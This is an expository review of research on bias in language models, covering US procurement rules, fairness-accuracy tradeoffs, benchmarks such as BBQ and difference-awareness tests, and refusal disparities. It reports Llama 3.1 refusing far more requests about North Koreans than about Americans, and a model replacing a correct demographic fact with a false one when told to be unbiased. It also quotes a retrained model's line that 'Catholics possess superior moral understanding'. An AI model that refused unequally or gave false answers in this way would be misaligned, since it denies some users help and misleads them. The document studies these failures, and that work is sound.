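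The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the government, has softened the language further in a new contract clause. The clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgements (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contractors must make reasonable efforts to have their models answer factually, and the government may still test the models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content". A Pentagon memo of 20 October 2026, by contrast, states that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

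### Values in accuracy and neutrality

The usual reply to the critics is that accuracy and neutrality also depend on values. *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (2026) makes this reply to the executive order. The paper calls the order's criteria for political bias and truthfulness "inherently contestable" and concludes that they turn federal contracts into a way to discipline developers whose models pursue progressive goals.

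Fisher and colleagues give more general reasons why complete neutrality is impossible. A moderate position is still a political position. Refusing to take a side tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. Even the ideal of neutrality prioritises certain values, such as tolerance and civility. An accurate answer can also favour one side. If a user asks how much of a budget should go to schools and gets the answer that the current share is 30%, they may take this as support for the current share.

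Tests of neutrality run into similar trouble. One of the standards that Fisher and colleagues describe is that a model M should answer a question x in much the same way whichever of two sets of background information, K or L, comes with it:

M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L)

If a tester asked the same question once as a Democrat and once as a Republican, a model that recommended voting for the same party both times would pass the test.

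OMB suggests that vendors report tests using pairs of prompts on political topics, which could catch some one-sided answers. The tester must then decide which prompts should get equal treatment. For example, a model that argued equally well that vaccines are safe and that they are dangerous might mislead people. Hagendorff cites a 2024 study in which training models to be more truthful increased their left-leaning bias. If that result holds, a developer may sometimes have to choose between the order's two principles.

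The order partly avoids this difficulty by letting a vendor comply with the neutrality principle if it reveals a model's ideological judgements, for example by disclosing the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model in ordinary language. This resembles Blodgett and colleagues' advice that researchers state their values openly. But disclosure may not reveal much. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) criticises OMB's memo for implicitly assuming that reading the prompt is enough, and a developer could produce the same slant through training without writing it down. Hickok (2026), in Lawfare, also criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

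The reply refutes the claim that harm involves values while accuracy and neutrality don't, but it doesn't show that every standard is equally partisan. Fisher and colleagues quote the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". Someone who asks for a picture of a particular pope and gets somebody else has received a wrong answer, whatever they think about diversity. A request for a picture of an imaginary future pope has no single correct answer, so the developer has to choose whom to show, as with the choice of an ideal distribution.

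Claims about harm also vary in how widely people accept them. People with very different politics can probably agree that a platform shouldn't delete harmless posts because of the writer's dialect. They are less likely to agree about the model that refused to celebrate white people's achievements. The order treats this refusal like a refusal involving any other race. Researchers who explain representational harm by its effect on social hierarchies may think the refusal matters less, because those hierarchies don't disadvantage white people. More accurate measurement wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

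Schulz and colleagues acknowledge such disagreements. They note that people agree more easily on whether an automatic door is safe than on what counts as discrimination, and they want society rather than companies to decide what makes technology fair and respectful. The executive order is a problem for this position because an elected president issued it, and it treats the idea of systemic racism as part of a destructive ideology. They could reply that democracy, as they understand it, requires equal rights and participation as well as elections. But critics who found "harm" too political are unlikely to find that definition of democracy more neutral.

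## When a demographic correlation is accurate

Most nurses are women, so a language model that associates nurses with women has learned something true. Machine learning researchers may still call the association "spurious", a word that usually suggests a mistake. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 287 papers to find out what researchers mean by it. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither thing causes the other, but only 12 of the papers used a causal definition. Researchers more often gave one or more of four other reasons for objecting to a correlation:

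| Reason | What researchers want from a model | Papers | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generalisation | It should use correlations that hold in new data | 126 | 44% |
| Relevance | It should use correlations that bear on the task | 104 | 36% |
| Harmfulness | It should avoid correlations that harm people | 80 | 28% |
| Human-likeness | It should use the correlations a person would use | 53 | 18% |

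The statistical definition of "spurious" doesn't match any of these. Bell and Wang give the example of the moon, whose phase affects both the tides and the brightness of the night. Tides and brightness are correlated although neither causes the other, and one could still be used to predict the other fairly well. The link between gender and nursing may well be causal, because the way people treat girls and boys affects which jobs they take. If so, the link isn't spurious in the statistical sense, but that doesn't settle whether a translation program should rely on it.

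The four reasons lead to different conclusions about the correlation between being a nurse and being a woman. A researcher who cares about generalisation can accept the correlation wherever most nurses are women. But Bell and Wang point out that researchers rarely say which new data they have in mind, and that no correlation holds in all possible data. The correlation's relevance depends on whether the program's task is to guess the nurse's gender or only to convey what the sentence says. Bell and Wang think its harmfulness depends on whether researchers want to represent the world as it is or as it could be.

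*LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) compares the gender that survey respondents associate with kinds of work to the gender of the people who do that work. The correlation between the two was 0.95 in the United States. In India it was 0.89 for formal jobs and about zero for informal ones, so a model that made the same guesses as people would probably be accurate about some jobs and not others.

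Even Bell and Wang use "spurious" in more than one sense. They call it a "true, stable, yet unfortunate fact" that online abuse often mentions minorities, and describe this correlation as non-spurious. By the causal definition it is spurious, since adding the word "gay" to a friendly comment doesn't make it abusive. They seem to mean that the correlation is reliable. The performance-based and harm-based framings can lead to opposite conclusions about a reliable correlation, because it can hold up in new data and still hurt people.

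### A nurse of unknown gender

Suppose a program translates 1,000 sentences into English from a language such as Turkish, whose pronouns have no gender. Each sentence says only that someone is a nurse. In fact, 900 of the nurses are women and 100 are men, but nothing in the sentences shows which. If the program must choose between "he" and "she", it could follow one of three rules:

| Rule | Correct overall | Women called "he" | Men called "she" |
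| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always write "she" | 90% | 0 of 900 | 100 of 100 |
| Write "she" at random nine times in ten | 82% | 90 of 900 | 90 of 100 |
| Flip a coin | 50% | 450 of 900 | 50 of 100 |

More generally, if the program writes "she" with probability q, its expected accuracy is

0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q

Suppose 90% of the people a system writes about are women, and the system refers to each person as "she" with probability q and "he" otherwise. Its expected accuracy rises with q, so always writing "she" is the most accurate rule. The error rate is 1 − q for women and q for men, so the two are equal only if q is one half. Lowering q from 1 towards one half makes the rates more equal, but it misgenders nine more women for each additional man it refers to correctly.

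Someone who wants the highest overall accuracy should therefore choose "she" every time, and someone who wants equal error rates should flip a coin. The coin also has the highest worst-group accuracy, at 50%, compared with 10% for guessing in proportion and zero for always writing "she". These are all measures of performance, so treating bias as a performance problem doesn't settle which method is best, even without considering harm. Guessing in proportion is best on neither accuracy nor equality, but it might still appeal to someone who wants the translations to contain the true share of women, 90%, rather than the 100% that always writing "she" would produce.

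The harm-based framing has no single answer until someone says what the harm is. If the harm is that a person gets the wrong pronoun, and it is equally bad for everyone, the best rule is again the most accurate one. Suppose instead that an error is m times as bad for a man as for a woman. The expected total harm is then

900(1 − q) + 100mq

This is a straight line in q, so its lowest point is at one end. The program should always write "she" if m is less than nine and always write "he" if m is more than nine. Flipping a coin is never better than the better of these two rules. Anyone who prefers the coin must therefore care about something other than the sum of these individual injuries, such as equality between the groups or the effect of the translations on readers.

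A reader of 1,000 translations that always use "she" never encounters a male nurse. If this makes nursing look like women's work, it may harm people whom none of the sentences describe, such as a boy who might have liked the job. On that view, the most accurate rule is the worst of the three. The coin flip would weaken the stereotype but misdescribe 450 women. Whether the translations change readers' views of nursing has to be tested separately from their accuracy.

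Language models have often behaved more like the first two rules than like the coin. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) reports that for occupations associated with women, models including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote "she" in more than 45% of completions and "he" in less than 4%. When only those two pronouns are counted, "she" accounts for more than 90%. But models don't always follow the real patterns they have learned. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* finds that models reproduce a country's actual gender patterns when asked about them, but favour men when writing media in local languages.

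### When the context settles the question

*The Bias Dilemma* (Deery and Bailey, 2022) describes a case in which Google Translate translated "Did you meet John's brother? He is a nurse" into Turkish and back again. The second sentence came back as "She is a nurse". The Turkish text identifies the nurse as John's brother, so the program didn't need to infer the nurse's gender from the occupation.

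If all 1,000 sentences had such a context, a program that used it properly would be right every time, while one that always wrote "she" would still be wrong about all 100 men. Using the context would also remove the difference in error rates, avoid misgendering anyone, and let readers learn about the male nurses in the text. The performance and harm framings therefore both recommend using the context rather than the stereotype.

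Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, derive a general result that helps to explain this agreement. They consider programs whose predicted probabilities are right overall, and two ways in which such a program can be unfair: its probabilities may be too high or too low for a particular group, or its errors may differ between groups. For a yes-or-no outcome, a weighted sum of these two kinds of unfairness equals

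mean squared error × difference in group prevalence

The second factor is how much more common a group is among people with one outcome than among people with the other. If this factor stays the same while the program's errors shrink, total unfairness shrinks too, and a program that makes no errors has no unfairness. Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness are best seen as complements. Their conclusion is convincing when a program can get better information, as it can about John's brother. It doesn't help much with the sentence about a nurse, because there is no further information to get.

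Many real sentences fall somewhere between these cases. Suppose the only clue is a first name that is five times as common among men as among women. Since there are nine female nurses for every male one, the odds that this nurse is a man are

1/9 × 5 = 5/9

or about 36%. The most accurate guess is still "she", even though most people with that name are men. The name would have to be more than nine times as common among men before "he" became the better guess. A male nurse therefore needs stronger evidence than a female nurse to get the right pronoun, because the program is using an accurate correlation correctly. The weaker the clues in a text, the more room there is for the framings to disagree.

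### The bias dilemma

Deery and Bailey think this kind of conflict is common in language technology. They call a system descriptively accurate if it reflects the world, or people's use of language, as it is, and normatively correct if it reflects them as they ought to be. If developers remove bias from a descriptively accurate system, they may lose accuracy and with it some morally useful information, but if they leave the bias in, the system may perpetuate or amplify it.

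They illustrate the first danger with an imaginary camera, the iBlur, which blurs anything morally objectionable. It would blur a man robbing a shop, so the police could not use the picture to identify him. The philosopher Rima Basu describes a similar conflict in people's beliefs. In a place with a history of discrimination, a person's skin colour may be good evidence that they are a member of staff, but it would still be wrong to assume so.

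Image searches for "CEO" are another example. In 2018, women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies, and Google changed its results to show a higher proportion of women. Deery and Bailey worry that such a change could hide the disparity from people who might want to do something about it. This loss seems small, because anyone campaigning on the subject can look up the figure. Their argument is stronger for live captions of a politician's speech, where viewers need the politician's actual words, however sexist, to hold the politician to account.

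Deery and Bailey acknowledge that whether developers face the dilemma depends a great deal on what a system is for. Speech recognition software has to transcribe a sexist remark, and translation software has to translate it. An image captioner has more freedom, because many captions fit the same picture, and a chatbot has the most. If a user asks a chatbot how obedient a wife should be, the task doesn't require it to repeat an old prejudice.

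Deery and Bailey therefore suggest controlling a system's outputs rather than trying to remove bias from the underlying model. This avoids much of the conflict, because a model can retain the fact that most nurses are women without applying it to John's brother. But when a sentence doesn't indicate the nurse's gender, the developer still has to decide which gender the translation should use, unless the program offers both, as Google Translate has done for such sentences since 2018.

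Some critics reply that language models aren't descriptively accurate. Deery and Bailey discuss a 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, who argue that the text used to train large models underrepresents marginalised people and overrepresents racist and misogynistic views. If so, nobody can defend leaving the bias alone by calling it accurate. Yoav Goldberg objected that reflecting the language of its training text is at least as valid a goal for a model as reflecting the world as it should be. Deery and Bailey add that better sampling wouldn't end the problem. Even a model trained on everything anyone had ever written would probably associate "nurse" with "she".

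A model can match how often words occur together, or how many nurses are women, and still get a given sentence wrong. Deery and Bailey describe a translation that calls John's brother, a nurse, "she" as "descriptively accurate about people's actual language use", because people do tend to write "she" near "nurse". But the translation is wrong about John's brother, and users would lose nothing they need if the system stopped making this mistake. The dilemma is real only if removing the bias reduces the kind of accuracy the system's task requires.

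### Accurate predictions of the wrong thing

A developer can also measure accuracy against a flawed target. In *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI* (2025), Cofone points out that a program can learn to predict only what somebody has recorded. An employer wants to know who will be good at a job, but its records show whom it hired. A parole board wants to know who will commit another crime, but police records show whom officers arrested again. Cofone cites criminologists who estimate that Black suspects are on average more than twice as likely as white suspects to be arrested.

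An invented example shows how this can produce a demographic correlation that is both accurate and misleading. Suppose a state releases 1,000 prisoners from each of two groups:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who reoffend | 300 | 300 |
| People whom police arrest again | 200 | 100 |
| Share rearrested | 20% | 10% |

A program that learns these arrest rates perfectly will rate members of group 1 as twice as risky on average, although both groups reoffend equally often. Training it on more arrest records won't help, because they all contain the same distortion.

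Toxicity detectors have the same problem when annotators misjudge posts in African American English (AAE). Someone who treats bias as a performance problem can object that the labels are wrong, and someone who treats it as a harm can object that people will have harmless posts removed. Both have reason to object to the system, so accuracy and fairness don't conflict in this case, though they seemed to.

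The argument doesn't rule out real conflicts between fairness and accuracy. Despite his title, Cofone claims only that there is no general tradeoff between them, and he proposes a test for when one may arise. One does arise with the bare sentence about a nurse. The nurse's gender is the thing being predicted, not a proxy for something else, and equalising the errors lowers accuracy from 90% to 50%.

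This is also a problem for another of Cofone's arguments. He says that some definitions of fairness already include accuracy because they compare error rates between groups, so pursuing them doesn't reduce accuracy. But these definitions only require accuracy to be equal across groups, and it can be equally low. His argument is stronger when he cites research showing that developers can often find several models with similar overall accuracy, some of which treat groups more equally than others. That isn't possible for the nurse, because the 1,000 sentences contain nothing a model could use to tell them apart.

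A developer can know that a label is flawed without knowing how to correct it. The table in the invented example gives the true rates of reoffending, but a real parole board would need separate evidence about them, and a correction based on a bad estimate could make the predictions worse. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2025), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, do report evidence that fairness constraints can improve decisions, though they say that only some interventions avoid the expected cost.

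### When groups should be treated differently

A model can also cause problems by ignoring a real difference between groups. The military draft in the United States applies to men but not women, so a model that describes it as the same for both is wrong. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) call the ability to recognise such cases "difference awareness". They reviewed 37 earlier tests of fairness in language models and found that 32 are based on the idea that a fair model treats all groups alike.

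Wang and colleagues wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of each set, the correct answer treats two groups differently, and in the other half it treats them the same. Four sets are about facts. One question asks which headwear a shop with a no-hats rule could forbid a job applicant to wear. The shop could forbid a baseball cap, but US law generally requires it to accommodate a hijab. The other four involve value judgements, such as which of two assumptions about people would be more harmful.

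They calculate two scores. If a model picks the right group in A of the 1,000 questions that call for different treatment, and wrongly picks a group in W of the 1,000 that call for equal treatment, then

difference awareness = A / 1,000

contextual awareness = A / (A + W)

A model that always treats groups alike scores zero on the first measure. A model that always differentiates between them can score well on the first measure but not on the second. Random guessing scores about one third on each.

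Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on older fairness tests, where 1 is perfect, but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models were better at contextual awareness but not at difference awareness. Telling models to be unbiased lowered their difference awareness in nearly every case. One model correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, then changed its answer to say that neither men nor women were. Here the attempt to remove bias replaced an accurate demographic correlation with a false statement, as Deery and Bailey feared. This can count as a performance problem, because the answer is wrong, and as a harm, because it could mislead someone trying to understand discrimination.

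The questions about values are harder to interpret. One set asks whether there should be extra efforts to bring Black or white Americans into an occupation. If Black Americans are underrepresented in it, the answer "neither" counts as wrong, but a person who opposes affirmative action would give that answer without making a factual mistake. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people may reject the values behind these sets. They invite users to choose the sets that suit their purpose and generally advise against averaging the scores.

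Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, gave the four sets about values to newer models. They asked each question directly, asked it again with an instruction to be unbiased and avoid stereotypes, and also tried a two-step method. In the two-step method, the model first decides whether group membership matters and then answers. GPT-5.6 Luna had these difference awareness scores:

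| Set of questions | Asked directly | Told to be unbiased | Two steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful assumptions | 17.2% | 0.0% | 41.9% |
| Harmful phrases | 27.1% | 8.9% | 43.6% |
| Affirmative action | 76.8% | 4.8% | 89.7% |
| Cultural appropriation | 39.8% | 2.1% | 55.8% |

Part of the fall in the middle column may come from asking twice, since repeating the question without the instruction also lowered the scores. Zhang, Wang and colleagues interpret the improvement in the last column as a sign that models have difference awareness but default to equal treatment because it is an easier judgement. The scores for affirmative action suggest instead that the two-step method made GPT-5.6 Luna more likely to treat groups differently, whether or not it should. In the first step, the model answered that group membership mattered in 96.7% of the questions, although it mattered in only half.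 The published figures imply that its accuracy on the questions calling for equal treatment fell from about 44% to 14%.

In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) found a similar tendency in an older model, Llama 3 8B. They asked it whether answering each of 1,624 questions correctly required recognising a difference between groups. It answered yes for 88.6% of them, but the right answer was yes for only 50.2%. They then trained it on another model's explanations of the correct answers. Its judgements became more accurate, but some of its explanations became more harmful.

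One question was whether a Catholic diocese may favour Catholics when it hires a director of religious education. The original model wrongly answered no, with the harmless explanation that hiring should depend on qualifications. The retrained model correctly answered yes, but added that "Catholics possess superior moral understanding". Pan and colleagues looked for explanations that had become more harmful in this way and trained the model again on safer ones. This reduced such cases by 72.6%, and the final model was right 68.8% of the time, up from 39.0% for the original model. A test that checked only the yes or no would have missed the remark about Catholics, because the answer was correct.

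## Whether performance measures and bias measures agree

The model in the Catholic diocese example became more accurate and more harmful, but NLP researchers have often assumed that stereotyping and unequal performance go together. A model that associates women with nursing and men with medicine seems likely to work badly for women, and weakening the association ought to help them. Researchers can test this assumption by measuring stereotyping and unequal performance in the same models.

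### Neutralising the word "northern"

Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, argue that the two things can be unrelated. The first is association bias, a systematic difference in how a model encodes words that refer to different groups. The second is a performance gap between groups of users. They start with an imaginary country whose people express their feelings in a vocabulary of seven words. One word is positive, one is neutral and one is negative. The other four are names of regions, which people use only as insults:

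| Who is writing | Regional word they use |
| --- | --- |
| Northerners | "eastern" |
| Easterners | "western" |
| Westerners | "southern" |
| Southerners | "northern" |

Everyone uses their insult and the three ordinary words equally often. A sentiment classifier trained on this text learns that all four regional words are negative.

Making a classifier less prejudiced against one group can make it less useful to another. Suppose a developer tries to be fair to northerners by neutralising "northern", so that the classifier no longer treats the word as a sign of any sentiment. Northerners gain nothing as users, because they never write the word, while southerners are served worse because the classifier now gets no evidence from a quarter of the words they write. How many more mistakes it makes depends on which label it assigns when it has no evidence.

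The change would help northerners who use the model only if they wrote "northern" more often than other people, or used it differently. Cabello and colleagues call this the "In-Group Affinity Assumption" and cite evidence that it often fails. Democrats on Twitter mention Trump and the Republican party more often than Republicans do. On Chinese social media, the names of male pop stars are among the best signs that a writer is a young woman, so correcting how a model treats those names would help young women rather than the pop stars.

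These examples show that the assumption can fail, but not that it usually does. Some classifiers flag "She makes me happy to be gay" as abusive, and gay people probably write sentences like that more often than others. Neutralising "gay" would then remove errors from their own comments. Cabello and colleagues allow an exception for reclaimed slurs, such as "queer", but think slurs are too rare to explain widespread performance gaps.

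They still think reducing association bias is useful for preventing poor inferences and stereotyped text. For example, neutralising the word "northern" could stop a program from repeating an insult to northerners, even if it never gives northerners better answers.

### Thirteen language models

Cabello and colleagues then looked for a connection in 13 real models, all from the BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA families, which predict missing words. They used three measures of association bias, each of which compares "he" and "she" across 60 stereotypically male or female occupations. The first measure uses sentences such as "___ is a chef" and calculates how much the occupation raises the probability of "he":

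log [p("he" when the occupation is visible) / p("he" when it is hidden)]

It then compares this figure with the one for "she". The other two adapt the Word Embedding Association Test to models that encode a word differently in different contexts.

Both measures of the performance gap use sentences that men and women completed, such as "After waiting three hours, Cal whined and started to ___". One is the difference between how often a model's first guess matches the men's answers and how often it matches the women's. The other gives partial credit for lower guesses, so a match in fourth place counts a quarter as much as a match in first.

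They conclude that the two kinds of measure are uncorrelated. RoBERTa-base, for instance, has one of the strongest associations on the first measure but the smallest gap when lower guesses get partial credit. They report only whether each correlation is positive or negative, saying that this makes the relationship easier to interpret. But they also publish every model's scores, from which anyone can calculate the sizes. Ignoring which gender a score favours, the correlations are:

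| Association measure | Gap in first guesses | Gap with partial credit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change in probability of "he" and "she" | −0.04 | 0.05 |
| Association test, encodings of single words | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| Association test, encodings within a sentence | −0.03 | −0.15 |

Five of the six correlations are weak. The sixth, 0.61, is fairly strong, and it has the sign one would expect if stereotyped models also served the two genders less equally. That could be chance, because with 13 models, unrelated measures would produce a correlation of this size in about one of every 40 comparisons, and at least once in six independent comparisons about one time in seven. But 13 models are also too few to rule out a real connection, since a true correlation of 0.5 could easily show up as zero. The results are good evidence that the performance gap can't be inferred from an association score, but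 much weaker evidence that the two are independent.

The comparison also covers only men and women, only English, and models much older and smaller than today's chatbots. Most of the gaps are below 1.5 percentage points, and the paper gives no margins of error for them, so some of the variation between models may be noise. Matching the words women choose is only a rough sign of how well a model would serve them in practice.

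Cabello and colleagues also question one of the four origins of bias that Shah and colleagues proposed, stereotyped associations in word embeddings. They add that a performance gap can appear without any of the four. For example, people with dyslexia spell in more varied ways than other writers, so a model may handle their text less well even if the training data represent them fairly.

### Text about women and text by women

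In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) asked whether associations in word embeddings predict how a finished program treats text about women and men. Their earlier result appears to match that of Cabello and colleagues, who studied text written by women and men rather than text about them.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues also used the Word Embedding Association Test. For a word w and two lists of words A and B, such as career words and family words, it calculates

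average cos(w, a) − average cos(w, b)

where a and b range over the two lists, and the cosine is higher for words with more similar embeddings. The test then compares the results for male and female words.

To get enough cases, they weakened stereotypes in some embeddings, for example by removing training sentences like "She was a talented housekeeper", and strengthened them in others. They then built each set of embeddings into a program that either detected hate speech or resolved coreference (worked out whom "she" refers to), and measured the program's performance gap.

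No correlation held up across tasks, languages and types of embedding. In coreference, there was a moderate positive correlation with one common type of embedding, word2vec, and none with another, fastText. In English hate speech detection, there was none overall. For the share of hateful tweets that the program caught, this was because a positive correlation among embeddings altered after training cancelled out a negative one among embeddings altered by changing the training text. In Spanish, there was no positive correlation overall for women or for migrants.

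Even before any alterations, the choice of embedding could reverse the gap. With fastText, the program's flags for hate speech against men were correct 10 percentage points more often than its flags for hate speech against women, but with word2vec they were correct four points less often.

Later researchers found that the correlation depends heavily on which words the association test uses. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeats the experiment with words taken from the test of the finished program. The correlation then becomes moderate to high for coreference but stays close to zero for hate speech. The coreference result makes sense because WinoBias, the coreference test, is about gender and occupations. An embedding that places "she" far from "farmer" makes it harder for a program to link the two.

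*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) reports that an association measure that had correlated strongly with several measures of programs' behaviour on the same dataset no longer did so when it was calculated on WinoBias instead (r² = 0.025). Bias measures may therefore agree partly because they share test sentences, and disagree partly because they measure different stereotypes.

Few common measures of performance gaps would answer Cabello and colleagues' question about users. Of the 22 measures that Czarnowska and colleagues put into general form, six compare versions of the same sentence, such as "I like Anna" and "I like Adam". Many of the others compare sets of sentences that mention different groups. A model could score well on all of these without being tested on anything written by members of those groups.

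### When the benchmark is at fault

A weak correlation can also mean that one of the measures is poor. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett et al., 2021) examined four widely used sets of paired sentences for detecting stereotypes, including WinoBias. It found that the datasets often don't make clear what they measure and rest on unstated assumptions about what a stereotype is.

Suppose a benchmark pairs "Norwegians eat a lot of salmon" with "Ghanaians eat a lot of salmon". The benchmark would count a model as stereotyping if it assigned the first sentence a higher probability, although that sentence is true and demeans nobody. If many pairs are like this, the total score is weak evidence of whether the model demeans people, and there is no reason to expect it to correlate with any other aspect of how the model treats them.

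Statisticians have a simple formula for how random error in two measures hides a connection between them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

Reliability here is the share of the variation in a score that isn't random error. If the true correlation between two measures is 0.8 and each has a reliability of 0.5, researchers will on average observe a correlation of 0.4.

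This bears on Cabello and colleagues' results, because their three association measures disagree. On the first measure, nine of the 13 models lean towards women, but on the other two, all 13 lean towards men. At least one of the three must be a poor measure of a model's stereotypes about gender and work, if those stereotypes are a single thing that can be measured. The formula covers only random error, though. A dataset that consistently measures the wrong thing can raise or lower a correlation.

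### How BBQ scores accuracy and bias

The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, or *BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021), scores accuracy and bias separately on the same questions. It has 58,492 multiple-choice questions about US stereotypes, each based on a source that documents the stereotype or its harm. In one, a girl and a boy stay behind after a maths class, and the question is "Who is bad at math?" The text doesn't give enough information to tell, so the right answer is "unknown". Another version adds that one found the class too easy and the other was afraid of failing, which is enough to answer the question.

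For the questions that the text leaves open, the bias score is

(1 − accuracy) × [2 × (stereotyped answers / all answers other than "unknown") − 1]

This simplifies to the number of stereotyped answers minus the number of answers that go against the stereotype, as a share of all questions. An invented example with 100 such questions shows how the two scores can diverge:

| | "Unknown" (right) | Stereotyped | Against the stereotype | Accuracy | Bias score |
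| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 80 | 19 | 1 | 80% | 18% |
| Model B | 80 | 10 | 10 | 80% | 0% |
| Model C | 50 | 30 | 20 | 50% | 10% |

Models A and B are equally accurate, but nearly all of A's errors follow the stereotype. Model C gives 11 more stereotyped answers than A, but its bias score is lower because it also gives many answers that go against the stereotype. C is worse than A if the harm is that a particular girl gets labelled bad at maths, because C makes that error more often, but A is worse if the harm is that girls are treated less favourably than boys overall.

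The two kinds of score are more closely related when the text settles the answer. Half of these questions have a right answer that fits the stereotype, and the other half have one that goes against it. If a model never answers "unknown", its bias score equals its accuracy on the first half minus its accuracy on the second. For example, a model that gets 96% of the first half and 88% of the second half right has a bias score of 8%.

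Parrish and colleagues found gaps of up to 3.4 percentage points on these questions, and of more than five points on gender for most of the models they tested. On the open questions, the errors of better models were more likely to follow the stereotype. RoBERTa-Base, the least accurate model overall, followed the stereotype in 56% of its wrong answers, while UnifiedQA, the most accurate, did so in up to 77%. A developer who improves overall accuracy therefore can't assume that the remaining errors will be neutral, although UnifiedQA didn't necessarily give more stereotyped answers in total.

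"BBQ: A Hand-Built Bias Benchmark for Question Answering" warns against treating a low bias score as proof that a model is unbiased. The benchmark has only about 25 templates for most categories, and its stereotypes are American. An overall score can also hide strong bias on a single template. On 72 questions from one template about untidy student rooms, UnifiedQA picked the obese student as the sloppy one 80% of the time and never picked the other student.

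In a newer audit, *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) wrote sentences whose content determines the correct label, then changed only the name of the country, company or politician. For example, if a country's funding claims collapse when its partners check them, the correct label is "not credible", whether the country is Sweden or Algeria. A model that changes its label with the name is therefore both biased and wrong at least once. Across 16 models, they found a bias towards Western countries and left-wing politicians, and more bias in larger models than in smaller ones. But they measure bias by shifts in probability, so a model can be biased by their measure and still get every label right.

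### How Anthropic reports bias

Developers publish some results of this kind in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, puts "bias and integrity" under "safeguards and harmlessness", alongside tests of usage-policy compliance and user wellbeing. This treats bias as a harm the model might cause rather than as a measure of its abilities. Anthropic reports that results in this area were broadly comparable to those of the previous model, Claude Opus 5. The new model was slightly more even-handed on political prompts and slightly worse on election integrity, though the latter difference was within the margin of error.

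In a June 2026 card, Anthropic divides "bias and integrity" into three parts: political bias and even-handedness, BBQ, and election integrity. Only BBQ is mainly about social stereotypes. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) calls political even-handedness "the lens through which we train and evaluate for bias in Claude". It defines the aim as treating opposing views with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis.

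Comparing the quality of a model's answers across political views doesn't fit neatly into either framing. It resembles measuring a performance gap, but the groups are defined by opinion rather than by race, gender or dialect. A model could argue equally well for both parties and still rely on gender stereotypes, for example by assuming that the girl in a question is the one who is bad at maths.

Even-handedness is also hard to score automatically. Anthropic used a language model to grade pairs of answers to opposing political requests, and checked 250 prompts with a second grader, OpenAI's GPT-5. According to the *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one of the answers sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user asked.

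### Refusals

A model can also treat people unequally by declining to answer. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) examines how tests that score the text of a model's answers handle refusals. Researchers often discard a reply such as "I can't assist with that request" before scoring because it contains so little to judge.

They asked three small models about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions. One set of questions was about attitudes, such as how the model would feel about renting a room to the person. The other was about decisions, such as whether to help with housing. Two of the models never refused. The third, Llama 3.1, refused far more often when the person was North Korean:

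| Questions | Refusals, North Korean | Refusals, American | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attitudes | 43 of 60 | 20 of 60 | 2.15 |
| Decisions | 58 of 60 | 33 of 60 | 1.76 |

A test that discards refusals can't detect whether a model refuses requests about one group more often than another. Scoring refusals doesn't solve the problem either, because most scoring methods treat a polite refusal as unbiased. Suppose a model receives 60 requests about each of two groups. For the first group, it refuses 40 requests and gives biased answers to 10 of the other 20. For the second, it answers all 60, and 15 of the answers are biased. The rate of bias among the answers is 50% for the first group and 25% for the second. If refusals count as unbiased, the rates become 17% and 25%, and the first group appears to be treated better even though the model refuses most requests about it.

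Kashif and colleagues saw a milder version of this with real scores. They tried seven methods: two dictionaries of biased or hurtful words, a toxicity classifier, and four language models acting as judges. Among answers about attitudes, Mistral flagged those about North Koreans 4.96 times as often as those about Americans, or 3.78 times as often when refusals were included. The toxicity classifier flagged no refusals.

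With one dictionary, HurtLex, the disparity appeared to rise only because the software split "can't" into "can" and "t", and "can" is in the dictionary. Apostrophes also caused an error in the search for refusals, which initially missed 20 of Llama's refusals about North Koreans because they contained a curly apostrophe instead of a straight one. Leaving them out would have lowered the ratio for decisions from 1.76 to 1.15.

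A better judge would not be enough, because each judge is given one reply at a time. Llama, acting as a judge, flagged 17 of the 154 refusals, and in 10 of those it identified the refusal itself as the harm. But it could not detect from a single reply that the same model refused less often when the person was American. Kashif and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both how often a model refuses for each group and how biased its answers are when it does answer.

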